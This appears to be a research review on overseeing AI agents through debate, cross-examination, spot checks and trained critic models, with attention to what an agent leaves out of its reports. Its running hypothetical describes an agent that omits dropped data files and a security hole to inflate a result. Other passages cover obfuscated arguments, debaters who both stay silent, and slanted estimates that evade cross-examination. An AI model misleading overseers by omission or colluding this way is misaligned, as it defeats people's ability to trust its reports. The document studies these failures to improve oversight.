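The opponent could win by pointing out that the second test left out 100 complaints, and that the old model also sorts 86% of the remaining 900 correctly. This gives the judge specific claims to check. An agent that expects its opponent to mention the omitted complaints also has a reason to mention them first.

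The opponent needs the log for this to work. With only the report, it would be in the same position as any other critic. It also has to notice the omission. In the experiments on medical notes, judges overlooked many missing facts even when they had the full transcript. Rewarding a model for finding omissions doesn't by itself make it better at finding them.

### Cross-examination

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano suggested adding cross-examination to debate, to stop a debater from changing the meaning of its claims as the argument develops. The opponent can question a copy of the debater from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen what followed, so it can't adjust its answers to fit the later argument.

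Suppose the agent says that both tests used "the standard data". When the opponent objects that 100 complaints are missing, the agent can reply that it meant only the data that loaded without errors. If the opponent instead asks an earlier copy of the agent how many complaints the standard data contains, the copy has to answer without knowing which number will help. If it says 1,000, the judge can see that its answer conflicts with the agent's account.

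Cross-examination still depends on the opponent asking about the right thing. The copy may also avoid the question or hide the same fact as the original. Cross-examination is most useful against an agent that changes its story, and less useful against one that consistently hides something.

In a more formal version from 2024, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, the debate concerns the result of a long computation. It works roughly like this:

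1. One debater claims that the computation gives a certain result.
2. It goes through the computation step by step, estimating how likely each possible outcome is.
3. The cross-examiner either accepts each estimate or stops the debate to dispute it.
4. If there is a dispute, the judge checks only that estimate, and whoever was right about it wins.

The judge can therefore supervise a computation far too long to check in full. But this version avoids the problem of omission, because the computation determines in advance every step the debater must go through. An agent working on an open-ended task has no predetermined steps, so it can leave one out without anyone noticing.

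#### Questions the agent can't steer

With no opponent, an overseer can protect itself by choosing some of its questions at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies how a person could decide whether to accept a claim by an AI that may be trying to mislead them. Its method counts a check only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI answers.

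In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule, which has to meet J requirements, has no conflicts. If the organiser checks one requirement at random, a schedule with a conflict fails the check with probability at least 1/J.

An overseer could do the same with the complaint-sorting agent's data. Suppose the data came in 20 files, two of which the agent dropped. If the overseer picks ten files at random and checks whether the second test used them, the chance of finding at least one dropped file is:

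1 − (10/20 × 9/19) ≈ 76%

The agent can't lower this chance by drawing attention to the files it did use. But the overseer needs a complete list of files and a reliable way to check each one.

### Arguments too complicated to refute

Barnes and Christiano also identified a serious problem with debate, which they called *obfuscated arguments*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one with a flaw that neither debater could feasibly find. Under the original rules, a debater had to identify a flaw in its opponent's argument or lose. A dishonest debater could therefore force a draw by making an argument so complicated that nobody could find the flaw.

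Naming an omission is often easier than refuting such an argument, because the opponent can point to a particular entry in the log. But the agent could then admit that it dropped the two files and present a hundred side analyses meant to show that they made no difference. If one of these analyses is wrong and the opponent can't find the error, the judge may dismiss the omission as harmless.

*Prover-estimator debate* is a later attempt to solve this problem. A "prover" breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an "estimator" gives each one a probability, which lets the estimator express doubt without finding the exact flaw. Buhl and colleagues explain that the scoring is meant to make obfuscation a losing strategy.

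The method assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't much affect the answer. But suppose an argument is correct only if all 100 of its independent steps are correct. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct, the argument has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. The verdict therefore depends on the difference between 99% and 99.9%, which an estimator would have trouble detecting.

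In unstable cases like this, the protocol returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues note that this avoids false answers but makes the protocol much less useful if it happens often. An overseer of the complaint-sorting agent could more simply have someone run the old model on the same 900 complaints. A new test may settle many disputes about omissions faster than further argument would.

### What have the experiments measured?

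In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, using texts that the judge couldn't see, and found that judges reached the right answer more often with debate. Zhang and colleagues report that in the consultancies between people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Of the results from these experiments, this most directly supports the idea that a lone adviser can mislead by keeping evidence out of view. The results don't show how much of that evidence an opponent would have brought out, since a judge can reach the right verdict without seeing all of it. Kenton and colleagues also note that debate stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

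#### A larger test with older models

Kenton and colleagues tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. The debaters and consultants were Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or weaker ones, all now long out of date. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. When they quoted from it, a tool checked whether the quotation was genuine. The tool could catch invented quotations, but not the omission of a passage that mattered.

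Debate gave more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every task, but consultancy was fairly easy to beat because the researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Debate also gave more accurate verdicts than a judge answering alone without the article, but not more accurate than a judge who had the article. It helped little or not at all on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked. These results are a reason for an overseer to read an agent's log, if it can, before relying on a debate about it.

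Ordinary oversight most resembles *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses its own answer, because nobody assigns the agent a position to defend. Judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or wrongly. In the equivalent form of debate, judges were much better at rejecting a wrong choice and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

All these results are about verdicts. Kenton and colleagues didn't report how often a debater quoted something the opponent had left out, although their tasks with hidden articles would be well suited to measuring that.

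#### A newer test with people and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

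| People's accuracy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant, and the small drop after consultancy was not. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The final scores differ by only nine points, which could easily be due to chance with groups of about 92 and 80 people, the sizes implied by the percentages. The experiment is good evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes, but weaker evidence that it does so better than consultancy.

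The researchers then gave the debates to AI judges:

| AI judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Consultancy also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Most of these judges could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had little to add and could easily lead them to wrong answers. But an overseer reading an agent's report can't use general knowledge to work out whether the agent dropped two files.

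The researchers also put a false belief about each topic in the AI judges' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the right statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% but was still usually wrong. If an emphatic report has already convinced a judge, an opponent may point out the omission and still lose.

Adding more judges does not reliably help. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts after the debate. When all seven were the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer in 16.5% of cases and a wrong one in 8.6%. When the panel mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer in 11.1% of cases and a wrong one in 27.8%. A lone judge that noticed an omission might therefore do better on a varied panel, or where the judges vote without discussion.

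We can learn even less about omissions from this experiment than from the earlier ones, because neither debater had evidence, such as a log or an article, that the judge couldn't see. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether arguments could change a judge's mind.

#### Counting what comes out

Researchers could measure whether debate reveals omissions by deliberately leaving facts out of agents' reports, giving an opponent the log, and counting how often the opponent names the missing fact. They would need to score this separately from the judge's verdict, because a judge can reach the right verdict for other reasons, or hear about an omission and wrongly dismiss it.

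Tests of debate would need to count false alarms, because an opponent rewarded for finding fault has a reason to present trivial gaps as serious. A fair comparison would give a single critic the same log and computing time. Otherwise, any advantage might come from the log and the extra reading instead of the debate.

### What both sides may leave out

An opponent has a reason to mention an omission only if it helps the opponent win. The dropped files help it argue that the new model is no better, but the security hole doesn't, so both debaters could read about the hole in the log and never mention it. The overseer could add a second question for debate, such as whether the agent noticed any problem the company should know about. That would at least reward an opponent for naming the hole.

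Sometimes both AI debaters gain from silence. If the company would end the project if it learned of the security hole, and both debaters get rewards only while the project continues, neither has a reason to mention the hole. This violates Milgrom and Roberts's condition that the parties' interests be sufficiently opposed.

Two debaters may also overlook the same thing, especially if they are copies of one model, as they were in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. If that model doesn't recognise that dropping the files matters, the point won't come up in the debate. Using a different model as the opponent might help, but none of these experiments tested whether doing so brings out more omissions.

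#### A correct verdict from selected evidence

A debate can end with the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater correctly says that it is, but also wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance, so it selects evidence that points that way. The judge reaches the correct verdict but may be wrong about the cause.

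Their mathematical results concern a debater that slightly slants its probability estimates to convey something beyond the question under debate. In the formal version of cross-examination, each slant can be too small for the opponent to dispute successfully, while the information it conveys builds up over many rounds. As a partial remedy, they let the cross-examiner challenge the average slant over several rounds. The smallest slant it can successfully challenge shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so averaging over 100 rounds makes the test ten times as sensitive, but it also gives the judge more work. The researchers haven't shown that this check would also detect withheld evidence.

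Evidence from both sides doesn't guarantee a balanced picture either. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) analyses two advocates who show only genuine results to a judge who doesn't allow for the fact that they choose which results to show. In the paper's example, a fifth of all results equal 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high estimate and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If the judge gives each side equal weight, its estimate is (9 + 4) / 2 = 6.5.

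A weakness of debates with equal speaking time is that each side can use all its time on its best evidence. Cao and Sun propose giving every result its own slot before anyone knows what it will be. If an advocate withholds a result, its slot stays empty and the advocate can't use the space for another one. Suppose 20% of results are 9s and 80% are 4s, and one advocate shows only 9s while the other shows only 4s. With many results and equal numbers of slots, the first advocate fills about a fifth of its slots and the second about four-fifths. The judge therefore sees 9s and 4s in roughly their true proportions and can calculate the correct average of 5.

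An overseer could use the same idea by having an agent register its tests before running them and then report a result or a blank for each. It could then ask about every blank, although the judge in Cao and Sun's main model ignores them.

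## How are critic models trained, and what does the training reward?

A critic can read an agent's whole log and still miss what the agent left out of its report. Training might make critics better at noticing these omissions, but only if the training examples show critics pointing them out or the reward favours doing so.

Most methods for training critics use *supervised fine-tuning*, reinforcement learning or both. In supervised fine-tuning, the critic learns to reproduce critiques that a person or another model has written.

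### Imitating people's critiques

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used supervised fine-tuning. Their models summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. The training went roughly as follows:

1. People wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them.
2. The model summarised more texts, and people wrote critiques of its summaries.
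3. The model learned to imitate those critiques.
4. People judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful, and the model learned to predict their judgments.

In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom was in the video game Minecraft. Training handles such a critique like any other, so the model learns to criticise omissions about as often as people did.

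The researchers then asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries, either alone or with eight of the model's critiques. Most of the model's critiques were about missing coverage. People found about 50% more flaws with the critiques. Criticisms of coverage increased the most, while criticisms of accuracy rose only modestly.

That is a count of criticisms, not a detection rate, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the medical study, in which judges overlooked missing facts. A one-paragraph summary leaves out most of its source, so a critic can always name something missing. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the flaws people found with help were fairly trivial.

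A stricter test used summaries that people had written to be misleading, each with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Other people found the intended flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 73% alone and 71% with help. Saunders and colleagues don't report how many of these flaws were omissions.

The models also showed signs of recognising flaws they couldn't name. They picked the better of two summaries more often when they judged whether each had any flaw than when the choice depended on the critiques they wrote. For summaries, this gap didn't shrink as models got larger. An overseer might therefore learn something from a critic's overall score even when its comments name no specific flaw.

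### Rewarding critics for catching inserted bugs

OpenAI later trained a critic called CriticGPT to review computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that a model had written, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.
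2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code.
3. The contractors rated each critique. They considered whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it included trivial or invented ones.
4. A *reward model* learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

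Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

The drawback was that critics which made more claims caught more bugs but also invented more. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by generating many critiques of the same code and choosing the one with the highest value of:

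reward model's score + m × number of comments

Each comment adds m to a critique's score. Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 before this addition and one with five comments scores 0.4. If m is 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, with 1.2 against 0.9. If m is 0.3, the long one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. The researchers don't know which balance is best for training other models. People working with CriticGPT were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented problems.

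#### Would CriticGPT's training reward finding a gap?

CriticGPT's training could reward it for pointing out something missing, because contractors rated the critique itself and could give credit for any real problem it named. But the training mostly used inserted bugs, and inserting a bug usually means writing something wrong. A contractor could also delete a safety check, but McAleese and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They report that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. If deletions were rare, training may have made CriticGPT less likely to mention them.

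The format is another obstacle to asking about omissions, because CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quotation from the code. It can still point out an omission if there is a related line to quote. In one published example, it quotes a line of encryption code and objects that the program never uses the tag that would reveal tampering. Similarly, a critic of the complaint-sorting report could quote the 86% figure and ask about the test data, but a critic would have nothing to quote for the security hole.

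Contractors also agreed much more about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, and the researchers suspect this was because the ratings were less consistent. A critic may therefore need training examples with known omissions, just as CriticGPT needed known bugs.

### Rewarding critics for a better second answer

Human ratings are expensive, so some newer methods reward a critic for helping another model improve its work. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics problems with known answers. An "actor" model attempts a problem, the critic marks the answer right or wrong and gives advice, and the actor tries again.

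An obvious reward for a critic is 1 if the actor's second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, but a critic can often earn this reward without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. On one set of problems, the smaller actor got 66% right without a critic. A critic that approved every answer would therefore earn an average reward of 0.66 if the actor changed nothing.

Critics trained with this reward became too cautious. They preserved right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. Rewarding the change in correctness between the two answers had the same effect.

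Xi and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 otherwise. Under this reward, a critic loses only 0.2 for spoiling a right answer, and critics became too aggressive. With each of the three rewards, critics got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, but worse at recognising the other.

Critique-RL therefore splits the training into two stages:

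- **Stage 1** rewards the critic only for judging correctly whether the first answer is right. Its advice doesn't count.
- **Stage 2** rewards it for a correct second answer, with a smaller reward for judging the first answer correctly. A penalty keeps the critic from changing too much from its stage 1 version.

The table shows results on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 7-billion-parameter models as both actor and critic. CTRL is an earlier method that rewards the critic based only on the actor's answers.

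| Critic's training | Final answers correct | Critic's verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.8% | 67.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% |

With smaller models, skipping stage 1 lowered the share of correct final answers only slightly, from 48.6% to 47.6%. Removing the verdict reward and the penalty from stage 2 lowered it to 47.3%.

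Rewarding a critic for correct verdicts helps oversight by discouraging both missed faults and false alarms. But the verdict concerns only whether the answer is right, so a critic loses the reward if it rejects a solution that skips an important step and still reaches the right answer.

Xi and colleagues also tried their method on news summaries, where a reward model's score replaced the known answer. After training, the critic's scores were much closer to the reward model's, and the revised summaries improved somewhat. In this version, the critic could earn a reward for pointing out a missing fact, but only if the reward model gave a higher score to the summary that included it.

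#### Training the critic and agent together

An agent's mistakes change as it learns, so a critic trained on its early mistakes may become less useful. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, address this by training the agent and critic together, a method they call ECHO. The critic's reward is:

r = ln((1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η))

Here s₀ is the agent's score before the critique, s₁ is its score after, and η is a small positive constant. The same gain in score earns a larger reward when the work is already good. If η is 0.05, raising the score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.41, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05.

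A small agent trained with ECHO averaged 77.9 across four sets of tasks, including online shopping and web research, while the same agent trained without a critic averaged 70.6. But a critique that leaves the agent's score unchanged earns a reward of ln 1 = 0, even if it exposed a serious omission.

### Learning from another model's critiques

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 or 8 billion parameters to advise larger coding agents every five or ten steps. The critics first learned to imitate critiques by Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers did not select by whether the agent went on to solve the task. The smaller critic then wrote ten critiques at each of many points in the agents' work, and a judge model picked the best and worst by how correct and clear the guidance was. Training on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* made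 the critic more likely to write critiques like the better one.

On a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the critics raised the share that each of the six agents solved by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. The trained 4-billion-parameter critic raised the share solved by one agent, GPT-OSS-120B, from 20.4% to 34.8%. An untrained critic of the same size lowered that agent's share to 16.8%.

#### What did the training change?

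The untrained 8-billion-parameter critic followed the required format in 43.4% of its outputs, and 19.3% contained invented commands. After supervised fine-tuning, 85.8% followed the format and none contained invented commands.

The untrained critic could choose among 12 categories of error, but it also kept making the same complaint: 330 of the 354 errors it raised were "verification failures", meaning the agent hadn't checked its work properly. It usually told the agent to run a test script. When a trained critic helped, it typically named a more specific problem and suggested a different approach. For example, when one agent kept running an editing command that added duplicate code, the critic told it to rewrite the file another way.

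Of the 12 categories, a missing check is the closest to an omission, but the results don't show whether training made critics better at recognising when a check really was missing.

None of the 12 categories covers what the agent tells its user. An agent could solve the issue, conceal a problem in its final report and still be classed as "on track".

#### Agents copy detailed critiques

Gandhi and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 itself as the critic. An agent based on Qwen3-32B solved 40.6% of the issues when the critic could suggest specific code, compared with 26.8% when the critic could give only general guidance. But the agents were often copying the critic. In 23 of 50 tasks that the researchers examined, more than 30% of the lines in the agent's final code came directly from the detailed critiques. With general guidance, this happened in only one task.

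The small trained critics worked slightly better when they learned from general guidance than from detailed critiques, with the same agent solving 13.8% of the issues rather than 12.6%. The researchers think a small critic can't reliably learn to write the code itself.

Copying could also be a problem in oversight. If a critique says that the report should mention two dropped files, the complaint-sorting agent might add that claim without checking whether it is true.

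#### What the teacher needs to know

If a critic learns from another model, that model must first be able to identify what an agent left out. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a related kind of training, in which agents learn to explain their own mistakes by imitating an expert model's critiques. Some of those mistakes were omissions, such as skipping a check that company policy required.

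The expert normally saw the correct actions and the grading criteria. When the researchers withheld these, the trained agents' success rate on customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points. Replacing the expert's detailed instructions about what to look for with brief ones lowered it by only 2.7 points. These figures measure the agents' success rather than the quality of the critiques, but they suggest that knowing the correct actions and grading criteria helps the expert more than detailed instructions do.

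### Learning from a weaker critic

An overseer may know less than the agent it is checking. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that a weak model can still give useful advice, such as "a condition is missing", on a problem it couldn't solve itself. Their method, *on-policy critique distillation*, trains the strong model:

1. The strong model answers a question.
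2. The weak model critiques the answer.
3. The strong model uses the critique to write a new answer.
4. Two filters decide whether to keep the critique. The new answer must be correct, and the critique must be relevant and useful as guidance.
5. The strong model learns to behave without the critique as it would with it. In technical terms, training brings its predictions for each next token closer to those it makes when it can see the critique.

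Even before this training, a weak critic's comments raised a strong model's score on an instruction-following test from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

During training, the strong model's score without a critic rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% on the instruction-following test. On a different set of 121 science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% but fell back to 39.3% by the end. The peaks probably overstate the gains, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the peaks and to measure the gains.

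This method never rewards the weak critic, so it doesn't teach the critic to find gaps. It could teach the strong model to avoid some gaps, depending on which comments pass the filters. A comment about a harmless omission could pass if the answer was already right, since the first filter doesn't require the answer to improve. But an accurate comment about a serious omission would fail if the strong model still couldn't reach the right answer.

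### When a good question earns nothing

A critic can ask the right question and still get no more reward than one that asks nothing. Suppose an automatic grader tests the complaint-sorting agent's new model on a hidden set of complaints and passes the work if the model sorts at least 80% correctly. The model sorts 81% correctly, so the work passes.

One critic now asks, "Did both tests use the same 1,000 complaints?" The agent admits that it dropped two files and adds this to its report. Another critic approves the report without asking anything. The sorting model is the same in both cases, so the work passes again. The table shows what each critic would receive under the rewards described above.

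| Basis of the reward | Critic that asks about the data | Critic that approves the report |
|---|---|---|
| Revised work is correct | 1 | 1 |
| Change in correctness | 0 | 0 |
| Higher reward for corrections | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ECHO's formula | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict on the original work matches the grader's | 1 if it accepts the work, 0 if it rejects it | 1 |

The company learned from the question that the new model may be no better than the old one, but none of these rewards reflects that. The verdict reward could even discourage a critic from rejecting a misleading report.

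The result would differ if the grader checked the claimed gain of five points. The critic's question might then lead the agent to run the old model on the same 900 complaints and correct the gain to zero, which would earn the critic the full reward for a correction. Such rewards can therefore train critics to expose half-truths when the grader checks the misleading claim. They are less likely to train critics to ask about the security hole, because disclosing it would change neither the sorting model nor the size of the gain.

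Rating the critique directly, as OpenAI's contractors did, avoids this problem because a good question can earn credit even if the final answer stays the same. But the rater has to know, or be able to find out, that something is missing. The contractors knew about the bugs because they had inserted them.

Of these studies, only Saunders and colleagues report critiques of missing content separately in their main results, and they count those critiques without measuring how many omissions the critic missed. They also trained critics on alphabetised lists that might be missing a word, but they combined those cases with extra and misplaced words. The other studies measure bugs caught, verdicts or task success, all of which could improve without the critic getting better at finding omissions.

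## What happens when models are trained on missing content?

In a few recent experiments, researchers have rewarded a model whose output left things unmentioned, taught models to notice when a question lacks a necessary fact, and trained models on incomplete answer keys. None of these experiments trained a critic to name what an agent left out of its report, but they show several ways such training could go wrong.

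### A reward that counts silence as "no"

In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe chest X-rays. The model takes one image and fills in a checklist of 12 possible findings, marking each as present or absent, or leaving it out. A second model, the checker, receives the checklist and one sentence from a radiologist's report, but not the image. It decides whether the checklist supports the sentence, which might be "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs).

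The checklist got a reward of 1 if the checker's verdict matched the image's label, which software had extracted from the radiologist's report, and 0 otherwise. But before the checker read the checklist, the training program marked every unmentioned finding as absent. So when there was no effusion, a model that never mentioned it got the same reward as one that looked for it and reported none.

The researchers tested the model on pairs of X-rays whose labels differed on a single finding, so that the same sentence was correct for one image and wrong for the other. The score was the share of correct sentences accepted, plus the share of wrong sentences rejected, minus 1. A checker that ignores the image scores 0. A false alarm means rejecting a correct sentence. The table shows averages over three training runs, each tested on new patients.

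| Checker | Score before training | Gain from training | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule comparing the sentence with the checklist | 3.3% | +12.6 points | −2.7 points |
| Independent medical model | 2.2% | +11.8 points | +3.4 points |
| Model used in training | 4.0% | +6.6 points | +6.8 points |

The training clearly taught the model something about the images, but the final scores are still low. The researchers had also required any rise in false alarms to be reliably below 5 points for the first two checkers, and only the simple rule met that condition.

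The three runs differed only in their random seed, but the resulting models left out very different numbers of findings. Before training, the checklists included 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. Afterwards, the three models listed 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. The reward didn't penalise omissions, so how much a model left out may have been largely chance. A different model trained in the same way ended up listing exactly one finding per image, with no detectable gain in its score. An agent could also learn to report less if the judge that sets its reward takes silence to mean that nothing went wrong.

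#### Checkers disagree about silence

Vosoughi and colleagues then gave the same checklists to eight checking models. They looked at cases where a sentence correctly said a finding was absent and the checklist didn't mention that finding. One small model accepted 1.0% of these sentences, the checker used in training accepted 64.0%, and another small model accepted 97.0%.

Entering unmentioned findings as absent brought most of the checkers into agreement, but it gave them no new information. Seven of the eight then accepted at least 97% of these correct sentences, along with 90% to 98% of the sentences that wrongly said an unmentioned finding was absent.

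The treatment of silence also changed how much the training seemed to have helped. On a separate set of 237 pairs, entering the absences and putting the findings in a fixed order raised the gain measured by the training checker from 3.8 to 6.0 points, but lowered the gain measured by the independent checker from 7.0 to 3.1. Neither shift was statistically clear by itself, but the difference between them was. A similar test with everyday photographs found no such difference, perhaps because the models identified about 95% of the objects correctly, which left the checkers little to disagree about. Anyone who trains an agent to write better reports should probably measure the result with more than one checker and state how each one treats silence.

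### Charging for silence

An obvious remedy is to penalize omissions. In a follow-up, the researchers applied a penalty of 0.25 times the share of the 12 findings that the checklist left out, so the penalty for leaving out three was 0.0625. All three models trained with this penalty listed every finding on every checklist in the main comparison.

The fuller checklists were no better at telling the images apart. False alarms under the simple rule were 3.5 points higher than in the matching runs without the charge. Most of the increase came from one model, which marked a finding as present in 46% of the images where the report sentence correctly said it was absent, compared with 28% without the charge.

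The penalty encouraged the model to fill in a box whether or not it had learned to recognize what belonged there. Similarly, an agent that loses reward for every blank in a reporting form could write "no data excluded" without checking. That might still help an overseer with access to the log, because it turns an omission into a false statement, which critics are better at catching.

The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to write the checklist that each image's labels implied. Most findings are absent from most images, and the model learned to mark nothing present on 432 of 476 checklists, although only about 18% of the training images had no findings. Giving more weight to the findings that were present solved this. The model then gained 15.1 points by the simple rule, compared with 9.7 points from a similar reinforcement learning run, though each figure comes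 from a single run. A critic that learns by imitating mostly complete reports could likewise learn to answer "nothing is missing" every time.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

A critic can notice a gap and still approve the report. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar problem in models that answer questions. Some of the questions lacked a fact needed for the answer, so the right response was to decline. A judge model read each model's reasoning to check whether it had noticed the gap, and its final answer to check whether it had declined.

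The researchers compared the original model with three alternatives. The first added an instruction to check whether the question could be answered before trying to answer it. The second used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or for declining an unanswerable question, −1 for declining an answerable one, and 0 otherwise. The third used their own method, *Judge-Then-Solve*. The results below are for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

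| Method | Noticed the gap | Declined to answer | Declined after noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| Instruction only | 56.5% | 52.7% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the model's rate of declining to answer by 34 points and its rate of noticing gaps by 19. The trained model still answered nearly a fifth of the questions in which it had noticed a gap. The instruction alone led the model to decline as often as the training did.

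Judge-Then-Solve requires the model to write down whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,091 examples of this format, then used reinforcement learning with an additional reward for behaving consistently with the written judgment. This almost eliminated cases where the model identified a gap but answered anyway.

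The method was less effective at teaching a second model, based on Qwen3-30B, to notice gaps. That model noticed only 73% of them, but it declined to answer in 99% of the cases where it noticed one, so nearly all its remaining failures came from gaps it missed. Training also made the DeepSeek model worse on answerable questions. Before training, it answered all of them, 91.8% correctly. Afterwards it answered 92.4% of them and got 86.8% right.

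A critic could be trained in the same way to state whether anything important is missing before it gives a verdict. This might help judges that find a problem but approve the work anyway. But missing information is probably harder for a critic to notice than for these models. A model solving a problem tends to notice a missing fact because it can't finish the calculation without it, while someone who doesn't know about the two dropped files can read the whole complaint-sorting report without noticing the omission.

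### When the answer key has gaps

To train a critic to find omissions, researchers need a list of what each report should contain, and they would probably ask a model to write it. Chen and colleagues tested how well models review answer keys and also measured the effect of using a model-written key to set the reward.

A 14-billion-parameter model wrote the answer keys. The researchers then trained a smaller model to give one acceptable answer to each question, with a reward of 1 if its answer was on the key. They trained a second copy the same way, but with a reference key. The two tasks were to give a word with a certain meaning and to give a number that fitted a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5.

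| | Words | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers that the model-written key included | 50.7% | 92.6% |
| Accuracy before training | 56.7% | 88.8% |
| Accuracy after training on the model-written key | 72.6% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy after training on the reference key | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Cost of using the model-written key | 18.5 points | 1.9 points |

The two lower accuracy figures in each column are averages of six runs, and the reference key gave the better result in every pair of runs. The result for numbers is more trustworthy because the rule determines exactly which answers are right. For words, accuracy means agreement with WordNet, which is incomplete. The copy with the reference key also had the advantage of training on the lists used to test it. The true loss of accuracy for words could therefore be smaller than 18.5 points.

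Wrong entries in the model-written key seem to have done more of that harm than omissions. Of the answers that key rewarded, 17.9% were wrong by WordNet's standard even after training, compared with 4.1% for the reference key. About 12% of the model's correct answers after training on the model-written key were missing from it and would have earned no reward. The researchers had predicted that training would drive out these missing answers, but this didn't happen in their fairly short training runs.

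The problem also occurred in a larger model. Training a 72-billion-parameter model on the same word keys lowered its accuracy from 74.0% to 70.1%, while training it on the reference keys raised its accuracy to 96.6%.

Both kinds of error in a list could distort a critic's training. If the list leaves out the security hole on the company's server, a critic that asks about security gets no reward and may even be penalized. If the list includes trivial facts, the critic learns to flag trivial omissions. The experiment suggests that researchers should check such lists for entries that don't belong as carefully as for gaps.

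### Learning from omissions in the news

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, trained a system to use omissions as evidence that a news item is false. It works in four steps:

1. The system finds similar news from the previous three days.
2. It splits the item and the related news into short segments.
3. A language model compares segments from the two, describes what the item seems to have left out and suggests why.
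4. A neural network combines these descriptions with features of the item's text and predicts whether the item is real or fake.

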